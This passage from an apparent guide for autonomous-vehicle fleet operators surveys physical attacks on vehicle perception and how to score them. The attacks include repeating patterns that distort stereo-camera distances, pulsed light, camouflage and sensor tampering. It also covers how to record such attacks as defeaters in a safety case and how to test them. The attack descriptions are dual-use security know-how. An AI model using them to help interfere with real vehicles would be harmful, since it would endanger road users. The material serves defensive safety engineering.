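*SoK* began with 124 candidate papers and kept 48, published from 2019 to 2025, which together describe 20 attack methods. Attackers manipulate what the sensors take in in 41 of the papers and interfere with later processing in seven, and some studies include both. The 48 papers average about seven a year, but an operator has to read more than that because the survey left out work that had not passed peer review.

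Other surveys count attacks differently. Gupta and Passerone (2026), in *Robust Vision Systems for Connected and Autonomous Vehicles*, list eight kinds of attack on vehicle vision. Only evasion, which means giving a finished system misleading input, closely matches a perception attack. Most of the others, such as poisoning the training data or copying the model, target the data, the software or the communications. Some evasion attacks need little equipment. In one of their examples, a round mirror reflected sunlight onto a 30 km/h sign, and the software read the sign as 80 km/h.

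Even an incomplete list for January to October 2026 contains nine new attacks. *Scratched Lenses, Shifted Depth* offers a useful way to sort them, by whether the attacker changes the scene, aims light at the camera or alters the camera.

Zhao and colleagues' camouflaged objects belong to the scene group. So does *Dynamic Deception* (2026), in which several pedestrians act together to fool the car. In *Towards Effective and Transferable Physical Camouflage against Multi-View BEV-based 3D Perception* (2026), Lyu, Zhou and colleagues tried to hide a whole car from models that merge the views of several cameras into one map seen from above. They covered a full-size Audi in a printed pattern and photographed it from different distances and angles with their own camera rig. On average, the pattern eliminated 51.18 percent of the detections the models had made of the car in its normal paint. The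 attackers had no access to the models' internals in this test. They ran the models on recorded images, so the result does not show how a moving car would have reacted.

Many cameras take several exposures in quick succession and merge them so that both bright and dark areas stay visible. This works only if the lighting stays steady across the exposures. In *Lights, Camera, Attack*, Domeke, Kühr and colleagues (2026) used pulsed light to break that assumption on eight camera platforms. Half of the frames from an iPhone 16 Pro became extremely dark, even though the attack added light. On a home security camera, the pulses triggered the low-visibility response in all ten trials, while steady light and randomly timed flashes never did, so the effect depended on the timing of the light and not just its brightness.

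The same team tested OpenPilot, an open-source driving system, in a parked car. Without the attack, its display showed a green path on an empty road and a red one when an object stood ahead. Under the pulsed light, the display showed neither path. The authors do not claim that detection, planning or control failed.

*The Spectrum Strikes Back* (2026) describes an infrared display that disrupts traffic-sign recognition and is hard for people to notice. The attacker can change the display or trigger it at will, so someone who inspects the site an hour later may find nothing. University of Florida researchers found three weaknesses in thermal cameras that heat sources can trigger accidentally or deliberately, according to heise online's *Study: How thermal cameras in autonomous vehicles can be tricked*.

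Attacks on the camera itself need time alone with the car. In *Scratched Lenses, Shifted Depth*, the attacker makes a small scratch that stays with the car after the attacker leaves. In the study Laskov describes, a team from Munich put tape over a LiDAR or a camera. Laskov points out that both sensors can be reached from outside the car and that owners rarely check them for tape. A fleet operator, however, can check every car at the depot each night. The attacker also has to touch each car, whereas a pattern beside a busy road affects every susceptible car that passes.

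### The running example: *Illusion of Depth*

*Illusion of Depth* concerns stereo cameras, on which the invented fleet relies for claim C1.1, that perception places obstacles within tolerance of their true distance. The camera calculates distance from the disparity, which is the gap between a point's positions in the left and right images:

distance = (focal length × spacing between the lenses) ÷ disparity

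Suppose the focal length is 1,000 pixels and the lenses are 0.12 m apart. A disparity of 6 pixels then means a distance of 20 m (1,000 × 0.12 ÷ 6). If the software matches the wrong points and gets 9 pixels, the obstacle appears to be 13.3 m away, and with 3 pixels it appears to be 40 m away. An error of three pixels can therefore make the obstacle appear about 7 m too close or 20 m too far away.

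Repeating patterns make such mistakes more likely because each stripe looks like its neighbour. Bhupathiraju and colleagues attribute the weakness to how stereo cameras sample pixels and how they are calibrated. They found that an attacker could use simple patterns to finely control the estimated distance of a real obstacle, without the machine-learning techniques that many other attacks require.

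They tested two widely used matching algorithms, three deep learning models, a model that combines stereo vision with LiDAR, and two commercial cameras, the ZED2 and the Intel RealSense D435. On the ZED2, they could make an obstacle appear up to 20 m farther away or 12 m closer. The 20 m error is more alarming for the invented company because a car that overestimates the distance to an obstacle may brake too late, which threatens C1 (the vehicle avoids obstacles). Making an obstacle appear too close threatens C2 (the vehicle does not brake hard without cause).

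The test with a real vehicle showed the second effect. University of Florida's *Simple visual patterns can trick AI-powered vehicles and robots, UF research finds* (2026) describes how the team projected a checkerboard-like pattern onto the back of a car. The perception system of the vehicle behind placed part of the car closer than it was. Half a second of this was enough to trigger emergency braking in a popular autonomous driving framework. A car travels about 5.6 m in that time at 40 km/h, but the team demonstrated the attack at speeds up to 40 km/h only in CARLA, a driving simulator.

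The best existing defences did not work. The team proposed its own, which uses similarity scores, a measure of how well two image patches match, to detect and suppress false distances. According to the university, the defence for traditional algorithms is a software change that recognises repeated patterns and keeps the system from choosing the wrong match. The deep learning models themselves had to change. A fleet operator could probably install the software change as an update, but changing a trained model means repeating many of the tests in the safety case.

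The weakness was already partly known from *DepthVanish*, which used repeated textures to disrupt stereo vision, including on an Intel RealSense camera. A company that had logged that paper could have added *Illusion of Depth* to the same record, and might already have had a test rig.

### Six questions for sorting a new paper

An analyst who opens *Illusion of Depth* on 15 September can sort it with six questions:

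1. Do our cars use the same kind of sensor or model?
2. Could an attacker get the access that the attack needs?
3. Do our cars drive in the conditions in which it worked?
4. Did the researchers show an effect on a whole vehicle, or only on a component?
5. Have they released their code?
6. Have they told the vendor?

The order saves work because the early answers can close a case quickly. The invented fleet has no thermal cameras, so the analyst can set the thermal study aside in minutes, with a note to reopen it if the company ever buys one. The pulsed-light attack targets only cameras that take their exposures one after another, so the analyst emails the camera supplier to ask whether the fleet's cameras work that way. A different brand of the same kind of sensor is no reason to close a case, even if the invented company uses neither the ZED2 nor the RealSense, because the Florida team found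 the same weakness in several sensors, algorithms and models.

*SoK* found that attackers could often fool cameras without knowing anything about the software, while most attacks on LiDAR and radar assumed full knowledge of it. Keeping software secret therefore protects an operator better against the LiDAR and radar attacks than against most of the camera attacks.

The conditions an attack needs rule out fewer attacks than they seem to. The pulsed light worked best in the dark, at short range and aimed straight at the lens. On the iPhone, its effect on brightness fell by about four-fifths between 2 m and 8 m. This drop is reassuring on a fast road, but less so at a red light at night, where someone can walk up to the stationary car. *PHANTOM* (Shuvo and Hossain, 2025) tested road art that looks like a solid object from the right spot. The art fooled object detectors in more than 90 percent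 of frames under the best conditions and in 60 to 80 percent under worse ones. It has to be designed for the camera's height, which an attacker can estimate from published vehicle specifications.

*PHANTOM* also shows why the fourth question needs care. Its success rate counts frames in which the detector was wrong, and it calculates the time to react from distance and speed. Neither result shows an effect on the whole vehicle, although the tests used a simulator with moving vehicles and the paper concludes that a car would have too little time for a safe manoeuvre. *SoK* found that most studies tested attacks in simulation or on recorded data and only some tested them physically. A missing whole-vehicle result is therefore a reason for the company to run its own test, because dismissing every paper without one would exclude most of the field.

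The table applies the first four questions to three papers from autumn 2026.

| Question | *Illusion of Depth* | *Lights, Camera, Attack* | Lyu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensor or model | Stereo cameras; also one stereo and LiDAR model | Cameras that merge successive exposures | Software that merges several cameras into one map |
| Access | A pattern on or near an obstacle | A light with a clear line to the camera | Control of another car's appearance |
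| Conditions | Real vehicle at a test site; up to 40 km/h in simulation | Parked car, light 3 m away | Full-size car, recorded images |
| Effect on a whole vehicle | Emergency braking | Not shown | Not shown |

For the invented fleet, *Illusion of Depth* passes all four and goes straight to the engineers. The pulsed-light paper stays open until the supplier replies. The camouflage paper also stays open if the fleet's software builds the same kind of map, though LiDAR and radar would probably still detect a car that the cameras missed.

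The last two questions affect how fast the company should move. Lyu and colleagues have released their code, and *DepthVanish* and *Dynamic Deception* also have public code. Domeke and colleagues released their simulation and their defence, which the company can use to test its own cameras. A lack of public code gives less protection than it used to, because AI coding tools are good at rebuilding a method from its published description. In the keynote at VehicleSec, André Weimerskirch of Block Harbor Cybersecurity warned that AI may lower the skill and money an attack requires.

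If the researchers have told the vendor, a fix may be on its way, and the vendor may already know which products the attack affects. If they haven't, the operator may be the first to tell its own supplier. The ethics statement in *Lights, Camera, Attack* covers consent and safety on public roads but does not mention notifying camera makers. The analyst should ask the researchers whether they have told the vendor. For *Illusion of Depth*, the analyst should also ask about the code in the same email.

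### Scoring the attack before and after publication

Step 3 of the standard's procedure usually involves a feasibility rating. ISO/SAE 21434 does not prescribe a method, but its annex gives three examples. The most detailed adds up points for five things an attacker needs, and a higher total means a harder attack. Breier and Hou (2026), in *Automotive Hardware Attacks*, reproduce the values:

| Factor | Levels and points |
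|---|---|
| Elapsed time | Up to a day 0; a week 1; a month 4; six months 17; longer 19 |
| Expertise | Layman 0; proficient 3; expert 6; several experts 8 |
| Knowledge of the item | Public 0; restricted 3; confidential 7; strictly confidential 11 |
| Window of opportunity | Unlimited 0; easy 1; moderate 4; difficult 10 |
| Equipment | Standard 0; specialised 4; bespoke 7; several bespoke items 9 |

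A total of 0 to 13 means high feasibility, 14 to 19 medium, 20 to 24 low, and 25 or more very low. *SoK: Security of the Image Processing Pipeline* (2024), an earlier survey, applied the same method to attacks on vehicle cameras.

Suppose an analyst at the invented company had considered the general idea of distorting stereo distances before September 2026. The analyst might have assumed that an attack would take up to six months (17 points) and require an expert (6), some restricted information about the camera (3), a moderate window of opportunity (4) and specialised equipment (4). The total is 34, which is very low feasibility.

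Once the method and code are public, a proficient person might need a week and no inside information. The window of opportunity and the equipment stay the same, so the score becomes 1 + 3 + 0 + 4 + 4 = 12, which rates as high feasibility. The score drops by 22 points, 16 of them because the attack takes less time.

Some published tables give different numbers. *Security Risk Analysis Methodologies for Automotive Systems* (2023) lists 10 points for up to six months, based on ISO/IEC 18045, the general IT security standard from which the car industry adapted its scale. The first total would then be 27, which is still rated very low.

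This change matters for C3, the claim that known ways of interfering with the sensors require more effort than the assumed attacker can make. Suppose the company had accepted any attack that scored 20 or more. The stereo attack's score has fallen from 34 to 12, so it is no longer acceptable. It doesn't help that other attacks are harder, because in the standard's example the easiest path to a given harm sets the rating. In the standard's example risk matrix, which runs from 1 to 5, the attack's move from very low to high feasibility raises the risk value of a major-impact harm from 1 to 4. C3 is now in serious doubt, though only tests can show whether the attack works on these cars.

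### Where the score misleads

The two totals look more precise than they are. If followers still need to be experts, the second total is 15 and the rating drops to medium. If *Illusion of Depth* comes without usable code, an expert might need up to a month, which gives 4 + 6 + 0 + 4 + 4 = 18, also medium. But if an ordinary projector or a printed board is enough, the attacker needs no specialised equipment and the total of 12 falls to 8.

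On the time scale, one month scores 4 points and anything longer, up to six months, scores 17. That 13-point jump is almost as wide as the whole band for high feasibility. Nobody can estimate an unknown attacker's schedule to within a week, yet an estimate of five weeks instead of four would have changed the first rating from low (21) to very low (34).

Breier and Hou, who studied attacks on the electronic control units inside cars, point out that the first attacker may need months to work out a method, while a follower only has to repeat it. In their example, causing a fault with electromagnetic pulses scores 27 for the first attacker and 11 for a follower with unlimited access. Smart-card evaluators rate working out an attack separately from repeating it, but ISO/SAE 21434 does not. Breier and Hou recommend scoring for the follower, since vehicles stay in service for well over a decade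 and methods become available in that time.

That advice suits C3 well. If the company had assumed from the start that someone would eventually publish a way to distort stereo distances, it would never have relied on a score of 34. Its safety case would have looked weaker at launch but needed less revision in September. Under that assumption, though, nearly every imaginable attack looks feasible, so the company needs other evidence that its cars are safe, such as tests of the whole vehicle under attack.

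A publication can lower an attack's score even if no code is released. *Model-Free Stealthy Attack on Vehicle Systems* (2026) compares two attackers who manipulate data inside a vehicle, one with confidential design data and one who needs only recorded traffic. The second attacker's score is 13 points lower, which raises the rating from low to high. A company whose scores include several points for secrecy should therefore watch for papers describing attacks that don't need the secret information.

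Analysts also disagree about the factors. Breier and Hou cite criticism from within the industry that the method gives inconsistent results and that people understand the window of opportunity very differently. One analyst may rate the window for a roadside pattern difficult because a car passes it in half a second, while another may rate it easy because the pattern can stay in place for hours. With the other factors unchanged, the first analyst gets a total of 18 and the second gets 9.

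The two simpler methods in the annex are worse for this purpose because they depend partly or wholly on whether the attack comes through a network, from nearby, through local access or through physical access. Breier and Hou show that both give every attack needing physical access a very low feasibility rating, whatever the design of the component, so tape on a sensor would get that rating automatically. A projected pattern doesn't clearly fit any of the categories, since nobody touches the car, but an analyst who classed it as "physical" could dismiss the attack without considering how easy it is.

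No version of the score measures whether anyone wants to carry out the attack. Weimerskirch said that confirmed security incidents in the car industry are still largely limited to theft and chip tuning (altering a car's engine software). The attacker gains something from both. Making a stranger's car brake brings no obvious profit, so an attack with high feasibility may still be rare, although someone could carry it out as a prank or over a grudge.

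An operator might also object that perception attacks are irrelevant because anyone can make a driverless car brake by stepping in front of it, which takes no skill or equipment. Under Breier and Hou's test, an easier attack makes a harder one irrelevant only if it is at least as easy on every factor and can cause all the same harm. Stepping into the road is at least as easy on every factor, but it cannot make a car brake late by overestimating an obstacle's distance by 20 m. The objection therefore applies to some extent to the braking that the Florida team demonstrated, but not to late braking.

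Finally, the feasibility score assumes an attacker, but the errors described in *Illusion of Depth* may not need one. Sara Rampazzi, who led the research, told the university that such errors can happen naturally, for instance when a camera is pointed at the stripes of a fence. The company should therefore give the paper to its safety engineers as well as its security team. They can search the fleet's recordings for fences and similar patterns and check whether the stereo distance there disagrees with the LiDAR.

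## Recording an attack as a defeater in the safety case

When *Illusion of Depth* reaches the engineers in mid-September, they can tell which claims it calls into question before they know whether the attack works on their cars. Before testing anything, they should record each doubt in the safety case as a defeater, attached to the claim, evidence or step it concerns. Until they do, anyone who opens the safety case will find C1.1, C1.2, C2 and C3 listed as established, while the doubts are only in a few people's inboxes.

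### Confidence as the removal of doubt

In *Eliminative Induction*, Goodenough, Weinstock and Klein (2013) recommend that people who write safety cases look for reasons their claims might be false, rather than for evidence that they are true, as they tend to do. The idea comes from the philosopher Francis Bacon, who held that a claim deserves belief only to the extent that the reasons for doubting it have been eliminated. On this view, a passed test supports a claim only if somebody can name the doubt it removes. A million kilometres of uneventful driving removes the worry that the cars will brake for ordinary shadows, but it doesn't show how they will respond to an attack pattern they have never encountered.

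The method, now usually called eliminative argumentation, expresses confidence as a pair of numbers. If people have identified n reasons for doubt and eliminated i of them, confidence is i|n, read as "i out of n". Goodenough and colleagues stress that this is neither a fraction nor a probability. In their example, a medical device has a keypad whose markings are supposed to be unambiguous. They list six doubts and eliminate four, including the worry that experts had reviewed an outdated design, so confidence is 4|6. The two remaining doubts are that the people who tried the keypad may not have been typical users and that they may not have used it in typical conditions.

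Goodenough and colleagues care more about the two remaining doubts than about the total of six. They are right to, because the total depends on how hard people looked for doubts. Suppose the invented company listed five doubts about C1.1 at launch and eliminated them all, giving 5|5. The stereo attack changes that to 5|6. A less thorough company that had thought of only one doubt and eliminated it would have 1|1, which counts as complete confidence.

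At least one supplier has used the method for a real certification. BlackBerry QNX, which sells an operating system for safety-critical products, adopted it in 2018 after preparing six safety cases with GSN and a statistical model. The company judged that the method made its safety case more honest.

### Rebutting, undermining and undercutting

Goodenough and colleagues distinguish three types of defeater using the argument that Tweety can fly because Tweety is a bird. If Tweety is a penguin, the defeater is rebutting because the conclusion is false. If Tweety is a bat, the defeater is undermining because the premise is false. If Tweety belongs to a species that flies but is still a chick, the defeater is undercutting because the premise is true but the conclusion may still be wrong.

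*Illusion of Depth* gives an example of each. C1.1 states that perception places obstacles within tolerance of their true distance, so an obstacle that appears 12 m too close rebuts it. C3 rests on the company's review of published attacks. The paper undermines that review because the review's feasibility rating for stereo attacks is now out of date.

The example of an undercutting defeater concerns claim C1.2, that the other sensors correct an error in any one sensor. The results of the tests with a sensor switched off are still accurate, but they do not show that the fusion software would reject a distance that is plausible but wrong.

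Rushby (2017), in *Assurance and Assurance Cases*, traces the rebutting and undercutting types to the philosopher John Pollock but says he does not find the taxonomy very helpful. The C3 example supports him to some extent, since an engineer could equally say that the attack paper rebuts C3 directly by describing a known attack that needs little effort.

The types are still useful for choosing a response. *Confidence About Evidence and Its Role in an Argument* (Goodenough, 2015) lists the options when evidence contradicts a claim: fix the system, restrict the claim, show that the contrary evidence is mistaken, or accept lower confidence. A rebutted claim usually calls for a fix or a restriction. An undermined claim may need only better evidence, and an undercut one needs a test or an argument that closes the gap between the evidence and the claim. If two engineers can't agree on the type,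 they should pick one, because they can still record exactly what is in doubt.

### Following the damage through the argument

Kelly and McDermid divide the work of revising a safety case into a damage phase and a recovery phase. In the damage phase, engineers recognise a challenge, mark the elements it directly affects, and follow the links from those elements to see what else it might affect. In the recovery phase, they choose a remedy and repair the argument from the highest damaged claim downwards.

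A challenge to a claim or a piece of evidence spreads upwards to everything that relies on it. It also casts doubt on its links to its context and to whatever supports it. A challenge to the context spreads further, because every claim beneath the challenged point inherits that context. For example, if the company responded to the attack by changing its ODD, it would have to recheck all five claims.

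*Illusion of Depth* casts doubt on the overall claim through C1.1, C1.2, C2 and C3. C1.1 and C1.2 support that claim through C1, while C2 and C3 support it directly.

A claim can sometimes survive the loss of part of its support. In Kelly and McDermid's main example, a nuclear reactor's control system has to respond within 5 seconds. An analysis of the code had put the worst case at 2.7 seconds, and the slowest response in tests was 2.4 seconds. Engineers then discovered a flaw in the analysis tool. The test result was still well under 5 seconds and still supported the claim, so the argument could stand while the engineers reran the analysis with a corrected tool.

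The invented company can't count on C1 surviving in the same way. C1 has its own evidence from track tests and simulated drives of the whole vehicle, but nobody put a repeating pattern in front of the cars in those tests either. Two lines of evidence protect a claim only if they would fail for different reasons, and here both have the same gap.

Damage to one piece of evidence can also undermine another. Kelly and McDermid acknowledge that a GSN diagram doesn't show these links, so someone has to find them by asking where each piece of evidence came from. Suppose the company tuned the virtual cameras in its simulator with the recordings it had made for C1.1. Those recordings contain no repeating patterns, so the virtual cameras may never confuse one stripe with the next, in which case a simulated drive past a striped obstacle would prove nothing.

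These rules identify everything a change might affect, and an engineer then decides what it does affect. Kelly and McDermid recommend recording the reason whenever the engineer decides there is no impact. For example, the tests run with the stereo camera switched off remain valid for what they measured, because a pattern cannot mislead a camera that is not running. Without a note saying so, a later reader can't tell whether anyone considered these tests.

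This caution takes time. *Safety Case Maintenance*, a review of the research literature, found that existing methods flag more elements than a change affects, and that companies still do the work by hand. Kelly and McDermid found that software is essential for all but trivial examples.

### Answering a defeater

*Defeaters and Eliminative Argumentation In Assurance 2.0* (Bloomfield, Netkachova and Rushby, 2024) describes how to investigate a doubt in Assurance 2.0, a stricter way of writing safety cases in which the argument should come close to a logical proof. A doubt is a defeater that nobody has investigated yet. Investigators attach a small argument to it to show whether it is justified.

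If the doubt is justified, the defeater is called sustained. The company then has to change the argument and perhaps the vehicle or, if the flaw is small enough, explicitly accept it as a residual risk. If the doubt is unfounded, the company refutes it and can keep the record for anyone who later raises the same doubt.

Bloomfield and colleagues recommend that a reply to a defeater usually dispute a specific step in the reasoning behind it. Such a reply is a second defeater aimed at the first, and someone else can challenge it in turn. Merely contradicting a defeater does not refute it. If one engineer writes "C1.1 is false" and another replies "no, it isn't", the disagreement remains unresolved.

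The doubt about C1.1 has three steps. Someone can put a repeating pattern on an obstacle, the stereo cameras then match the wrong parts of the pattern, and nothing later in the software corrects the distance. An engineer might dispute the second step because the fleet uses a different make of camera. *DepthVanish* casts doubt on that objection, since its patterns misled two stereo methods of different designs. Only a test on the fleet's own hardware can settle whether its cameras would be misled too.

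Another engineer might dispute the third step by arguing that the LiDAR will overrule the cameras. That argument relies on C1.2, which the same paper has called into question, so nobody can use C1.2 to close the defeater against C1.1 while the defeater against C1.2 is open. This dependency is easy to miss when different people are responsible for the two records.

Every defeater needs a recorded decision, or disposition: refuted, mitigated, accepted as residual risk, or still open. A sustained defeater stays open until the company mitigates it or accepts the risk. Bloomfield and Rushby insist in *Assessing Confidence with Assurance 2.0* (2022) that accepting a risk should be a conscious decision that appears in the safety case. A company that stops discussing a doubt has not accepted the risk in this sense.

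In Assurance 2.0, an uninvestigated defeater leaves its claim unsupported, and the overall claim with it. Bloomfield and colleagues expect such defeaters to appear only briefly, while people are developing or assessing a safety case. The rule is much harder to meet for a fleet in service, because new attack papers appear most months and the claim that the fleet is acceptably safe could be unsupported for much of the year.

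Eliminative argumentation is less strict, since one new doubt only moves C1.1 from 5|5 to 5|6. That small change is misleading if the new doubt concerns an attack that could cause a crash. The company is probably better off with the strict rule and a deadline for every open defeater. Someone then has to decide by the deadline whether the cars should keep driving while the overall claim lacks full support.

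### The four records for *Illusion of Depth*

The invented company opens four defeaters on 15 September. It begins rebutting and undercutting defeaters with "Unless" and undermining defeaters with "But", following the convention of Goodenough and colleagues.

| Record | Claim and type | Statement | Owner | Decision due |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| D1 | C1.1, rebutting | Unless a repeating pattern on an obstacle moves its perceived distance out of tolerance | Head of perception | 30 October |
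| D2 | C2, rebutting | Unless an obstacle that appears too close makes the car brake hard | Head of planning | 30 October |
| D3 | C1.2, undercutting | Unless the fusion software follows a wrong stereo distance when LiDAR and radar contradict it | Head of sensor fusion | 30 October |
| D4 | C3, undermining | But the review assumed up to six months of expert work, and a follower may need a week | Head of security | 22 September |

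All four defeaters start as open. D4 is due first because it only requires the head of security to rescore the attack, while the other three depend on tests.

D1 concerns only some scenes, so C1.1 may still hold for every obstacle without a repeating pattern. The company could rewrite C1.1 to cover only those obstacles, which would remove the contradiction. But C1.1 would then no longer support C1 for fences and striped barriers, which the car still has to avoid. Kelly and McDermid warn that a repair can damage other parts of an argument, so engineers should trace its effects as they would those of the original challenge.

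The engineers also have to decide whether similar papers need their own records. Zhao and colleagues made objects that blend into their surroundings in the stereo depth estimate. This also produces a wrong distance, as in D1, but software that recognises repeated patterns might close D1 without helping against an object that uses some other texture. A sensible rule is to open a separate record whenever closing it could require a different test or fix.

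### Categories and cards

Gohar, Hunter and colleagues (2025), in *A Taxonomy of Real-World Defeaters in Safety Assurance Cases*, tried to establish what kinds of defeater occur in practice. They searched two decades of literature and found many papers with partial safety cases but no defeaters. In the end they had six safety arguments from ten papers, including their own work on small drones. Two of the authors independently labelled each defeater, and the team merged overlapping labels into seven categories:

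| Category | What is wrong |
|---|---|
| Logical fallacies | The reasoning, for example a circular argument |
| Contextual | Conditions in use, such as weather, faults or human error |
| Evidence validity | The data, tests or measurements |
| Requirements | Safety requirements that are missing, ambiguous or out of date |
| Structural | The design, for example the lack of a backup |
| Adversarial | Someone deliberately interferes |
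| Uncertainty | Gaps in knowledge, randomness or something nobody has foreseen |

The adversarial category is the least detailed, with one subtype, malicious intent, illustrated by someone jamming a drone's radio link. The paper refers readers to other taxonomies for attacks on computer vision and machine learning.

*Illusion of Depth* fits at least three of the categories. It is adversarial if someone projects the pattern, contextual if the pattern is an ordinary fence, and a problem of evidence validity because the company never tested such patterns. The taxonomy is therefore more useful as a checklist than as a way to assign each paper to one category. An engineer who classifies the paper as adversarial and then checks the other six categories might well think of the fence. Gohar and colleagues warn that fixed categories can also discourage people from thinking of new kinds of defeater,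 and six arguments are a small basis for any classification.

In *Defeater Cards*, the same group (Gohar, Hunter and colleagues, 2026) then drew on 46 papers to derive 16 criteria for a good record of a defeater, such as stating who raised the doubt, what assumptions it rests on and what risk remains after mitigation. They turned these criteria into a one-page form that starts with an identifier, type, version, date and status, followed by fields for what is in doubt, why it matters, who contributed, when it arises, where it applies and how to deal with it.

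One of their completed cards resembles the doubt about C1.2. It concerns a drone that avoids other aircraft by combining radar, a camera and the position signals that aircraft broadcast. The safety argument was based on the assumption that several sensors would make detection more reliable. According to the card, fusion amplifies shared errors when the individual sensors are poorly calibrated. In two of eight test flights, the drone's evasive manoeuvres came more than 1.5 seconds late. The proposed mitigation keeps the camera from pointing towards the sun, but it is not available on every airframe. It also does not address radar clutter, which the card lists as another cause, so it makes sense that the status is still "open".

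The form has no field for the person who must resolve the defeater or for a deadline. Its "who" section records the contributors' expertise. An operator with a fleet on the road should add both fields, because without them even a well-described defeater can stay open indefinitely. Gohar and colleagues have not yet run a user study, so nobody knows whether the cards lead to better decisions. They have published twelve more cards from seven systems for others to build on.

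### How well experts agree

Even a complete record depends on someone's judgement that the doubt is worth pursuing. The best evidence on how consistent such judgements are comes from research in which the language model GPT-4 generated defeaters for two industrial safety cases. One covers a car's adaptive cruise control and has 317 elements, and the other covers the system that protects the Large Hadron Collider, CERN's particle accelerator, and has 506.

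The results were useful but uneven. *AI-Supported Eliminative Argumentation* (Viger, 2025) reports that about 52 percent of the 171 defeaters gave concrete information on what was wrong, where and why. About 5 percent were beyond repair, for instance because they were incoherent. In a separate study, eight practitioners added about 32 percent of the generated defeaters to their safety cases. About 23 percent of defeaters came only from the people and about 30 percent only from the model, which is a good reason to use both. The model was GPT-4, which is several generations old, so a current one would probably do better.

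Viger argues that using a language model to suggest defeaters is fairly safe, because an invented defeater creates false doubt, which is less dangerous than the false confidence created by an invented reassurance. This is true of a single defeater, but many invented defeaters can hide a real one.

Newer models will not necessarily make human judges more consistent. Rohlinger, Ratiu and Wagner (2026), in *Automating Quality Assessment of LLM-Generated Defeaters*, analysed the scores of two reviewers who had rated each part of every defeater as 0 (absent or unacceptable), 1 (generic) or 2 (specific and reasonable). They measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which corrects for the agreement that chance alone would produce:

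kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

A value of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no better than chance.

| Part of the defeater | Cruise control | CERN |
|---|---|---|
| What is wrong | 0.383 | 0.167 |
| Where in the argument | 0.442 | 0.329 |
| Why it is a problem | −0.024 | 0.147 |

The lowest kappa is for the reasons given for the cruise control defeaters. The reviewers gave the same score to 42 of 75 reasons, or 56 percent, while chance would have produced about 57 percent. Kappa makes a large correction for chance here because both reviewers gave most of the reasons a 2, which makes chance agreement very likely. Even without that correction, the two experts disagreed on 33 of 75 reasons, so they are not a reliable filter.

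Rohlinger and colleagues then trained software to grade defeaters. They trained it mainly on defeaters the reviewers had agreed on and tested it on those where the reviewers had disagreed. They report an average F1 score of 0.84, where 1 is perfect, but this appears to count a grade as correct if it matched either reviewer. The software scored between 0.43 and 0.69 when compared with each reviewer separately.

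The grader also gave the top score of 2 in 169 of 184 ratings of what was wrong and why (92 percent), compared with 62 percent for the reviewers. When one reviewer gives a 1 and the other a 2, a grader that almost always gives a 2 will match one of them almost every time. The 0.84 is therefore weak evidence that the grader can judge defeaters.

For D1 to D4, the invented company should have two people assess each reason separately and record any disagreement, because a single reviewer might dismiss a doubt that another would take seriously.

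### Defeaters and hazard analysis

A more basic objection is that people may treat a search for defeaters as a safety analysis. Rohlinger and colleagues attribute this objection to a 2025 paper by Graydon, who observed that authors had begun to use "defeater" for hazards and failure conditions as well as for flaws in reasoning. They report that Graydon suggests a generic search for defeaters may not replace safety analysis.

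D1 records that a distance may be wrong, but not what harm that could cause. A car that judges a stationary lorry to be 20 m farther away than it is could hit it at speed, while the same error at low speed in a car park might only make the car stop late. Engineers need a hazard analysis to work through speeds, road surfaces and other traffic systematically, because they might never consider these if they only asked what could be wrong with C1.1.

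Bloomfield and colleagues offer a partial reply. They compare a defeater in an argument to a hazard in a system, and the systematic search for defeaters to hazard analysis. They also note that some defeaters may reveal hazards nobody had considered, but they do not propose dropping hazard analysis. Gohar and colleagues also distinguish hazard analysis from the use of defeaters, because fault tree analysis is used to find the events that lead to a hazard, whereas defeaters identify weaknesses in the argument.

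Graydon's objection is persuasive against a company that asks a language model for a list of doubts and then considers its safety analysis finished. It is weaker against D1, which comes from a specific experiment. The company should still add "obstacle appears farther away than it is" to its hazard analysis on the day it opens D1, because recording a defeater and analyzing hazards produce different results.

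### How records go wrong

Some defeaters are too vague to test. Gohar and colleagues found several in the literature that amounted to "Unless it doesn't work". The equivalent for C1.1 would be "Unless an attack fools the perception system". The company could never refute this, because there would always be another attack to try. D1 specifies a kind of pattern and a measurable effect, so a test can provide evidence for or against it.

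Other defeaters are closed by assertion. If the head of perception closes D1 with the words "LiDAR provides redundancy", the reply only repeats C1.2, even though the record looks finished. A reviewer can catch this by checking whether the closing note adds anything to the claims already in the safety case when the defeater was opened. If it doesn't, the defeater should be reopened.

A defeater can also be recorded against the wrong claim. *Illusion of Depth* is a security paper, so a busy analyst might open only D4. The head of security could then rescore the attack, revise C3 and close the record, and C1.1 would still look sound. Clerical errors have a similar effect. In *Defeater Cards*, the text attaches the drone example to claim G1.2, but the card lists C3.2. In a safety case with hundreds of claims, such an error could send the defeater to someone who has no reason to act on it.

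The last problem is the number of defeaters. The 171 machine-generated defeaters came from nine fragments of argument, or 19 per fragment. At that rate, a safety case with 30 fragments would produce 570. Under the strict rule of Assurance 2.0, one open defeater leaves the overall claim unsupported, so the top of the diagram looks the same with one open as with 570, and people will soon stop paying attention to it.

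A long list also makes it easier to mislead an auditor. Gohar and colleagues use the term "defeater hacking" for choosing, omitting or misclassifying defeaters so that a safety case looks robust. A company could close 500 trivial defeaters, report that it had resolved 99 percent of the total, and leave D1 unresolved.

The invented company can limit the number of machine-generated defeaters by rejecting any that don't state what is wrong, where and why, and by merging those that the same test would settle. It should also report the age of the oldest open defeater under each claim, because the total number of open defeaters can fall every month while the most serious one stays open.

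## Testing whether the attack works on the deployed vehicle

D1, D2 and D3 all depend on how the invented company's own cars react to a repeating pattern, and nobody has tested that yet. The success rates in attack papers can't replace that test, because many of them only count the video frames in which a detector was wrong. The car may still drive correctly despite a few such frames, because tracking can maintain an object's estimated position and fusion can give more weight to another sensor.

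### From wrong frames to wrong driving

Wang, Luo and colleagues (2023), in *Does Physical Adversarial Example Really Matter to Autonomous Driving?*, measured how often detection errors in individual camera frames cause driving errors. They took published attacks that hide stop signs from cameras, printed the altered signs, filmed them from 45 m down to 4 m away, and ran object detectors on the videos. In a driving simulator, they then deleted the same share of stop sign detections at each distance as the detectors had missed in the videos, and let the tracking, planning and control software drive the car.

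The most effective attack succeeded 71.2 percent of the time against the detectors alone. In the simulator, none of the attacks made the car run a stop sign at any speed where it stopped correctly without an attack. Each test had ten runs, at speeds between 25 and 35 mph. The attacks worked mostly at long range, before the car needed to detect the sign. At 30 mph the car needs about 15 m to brake, and under one attack the detector still found the sign in 90.4 percent of frames at 15 to 20 m.

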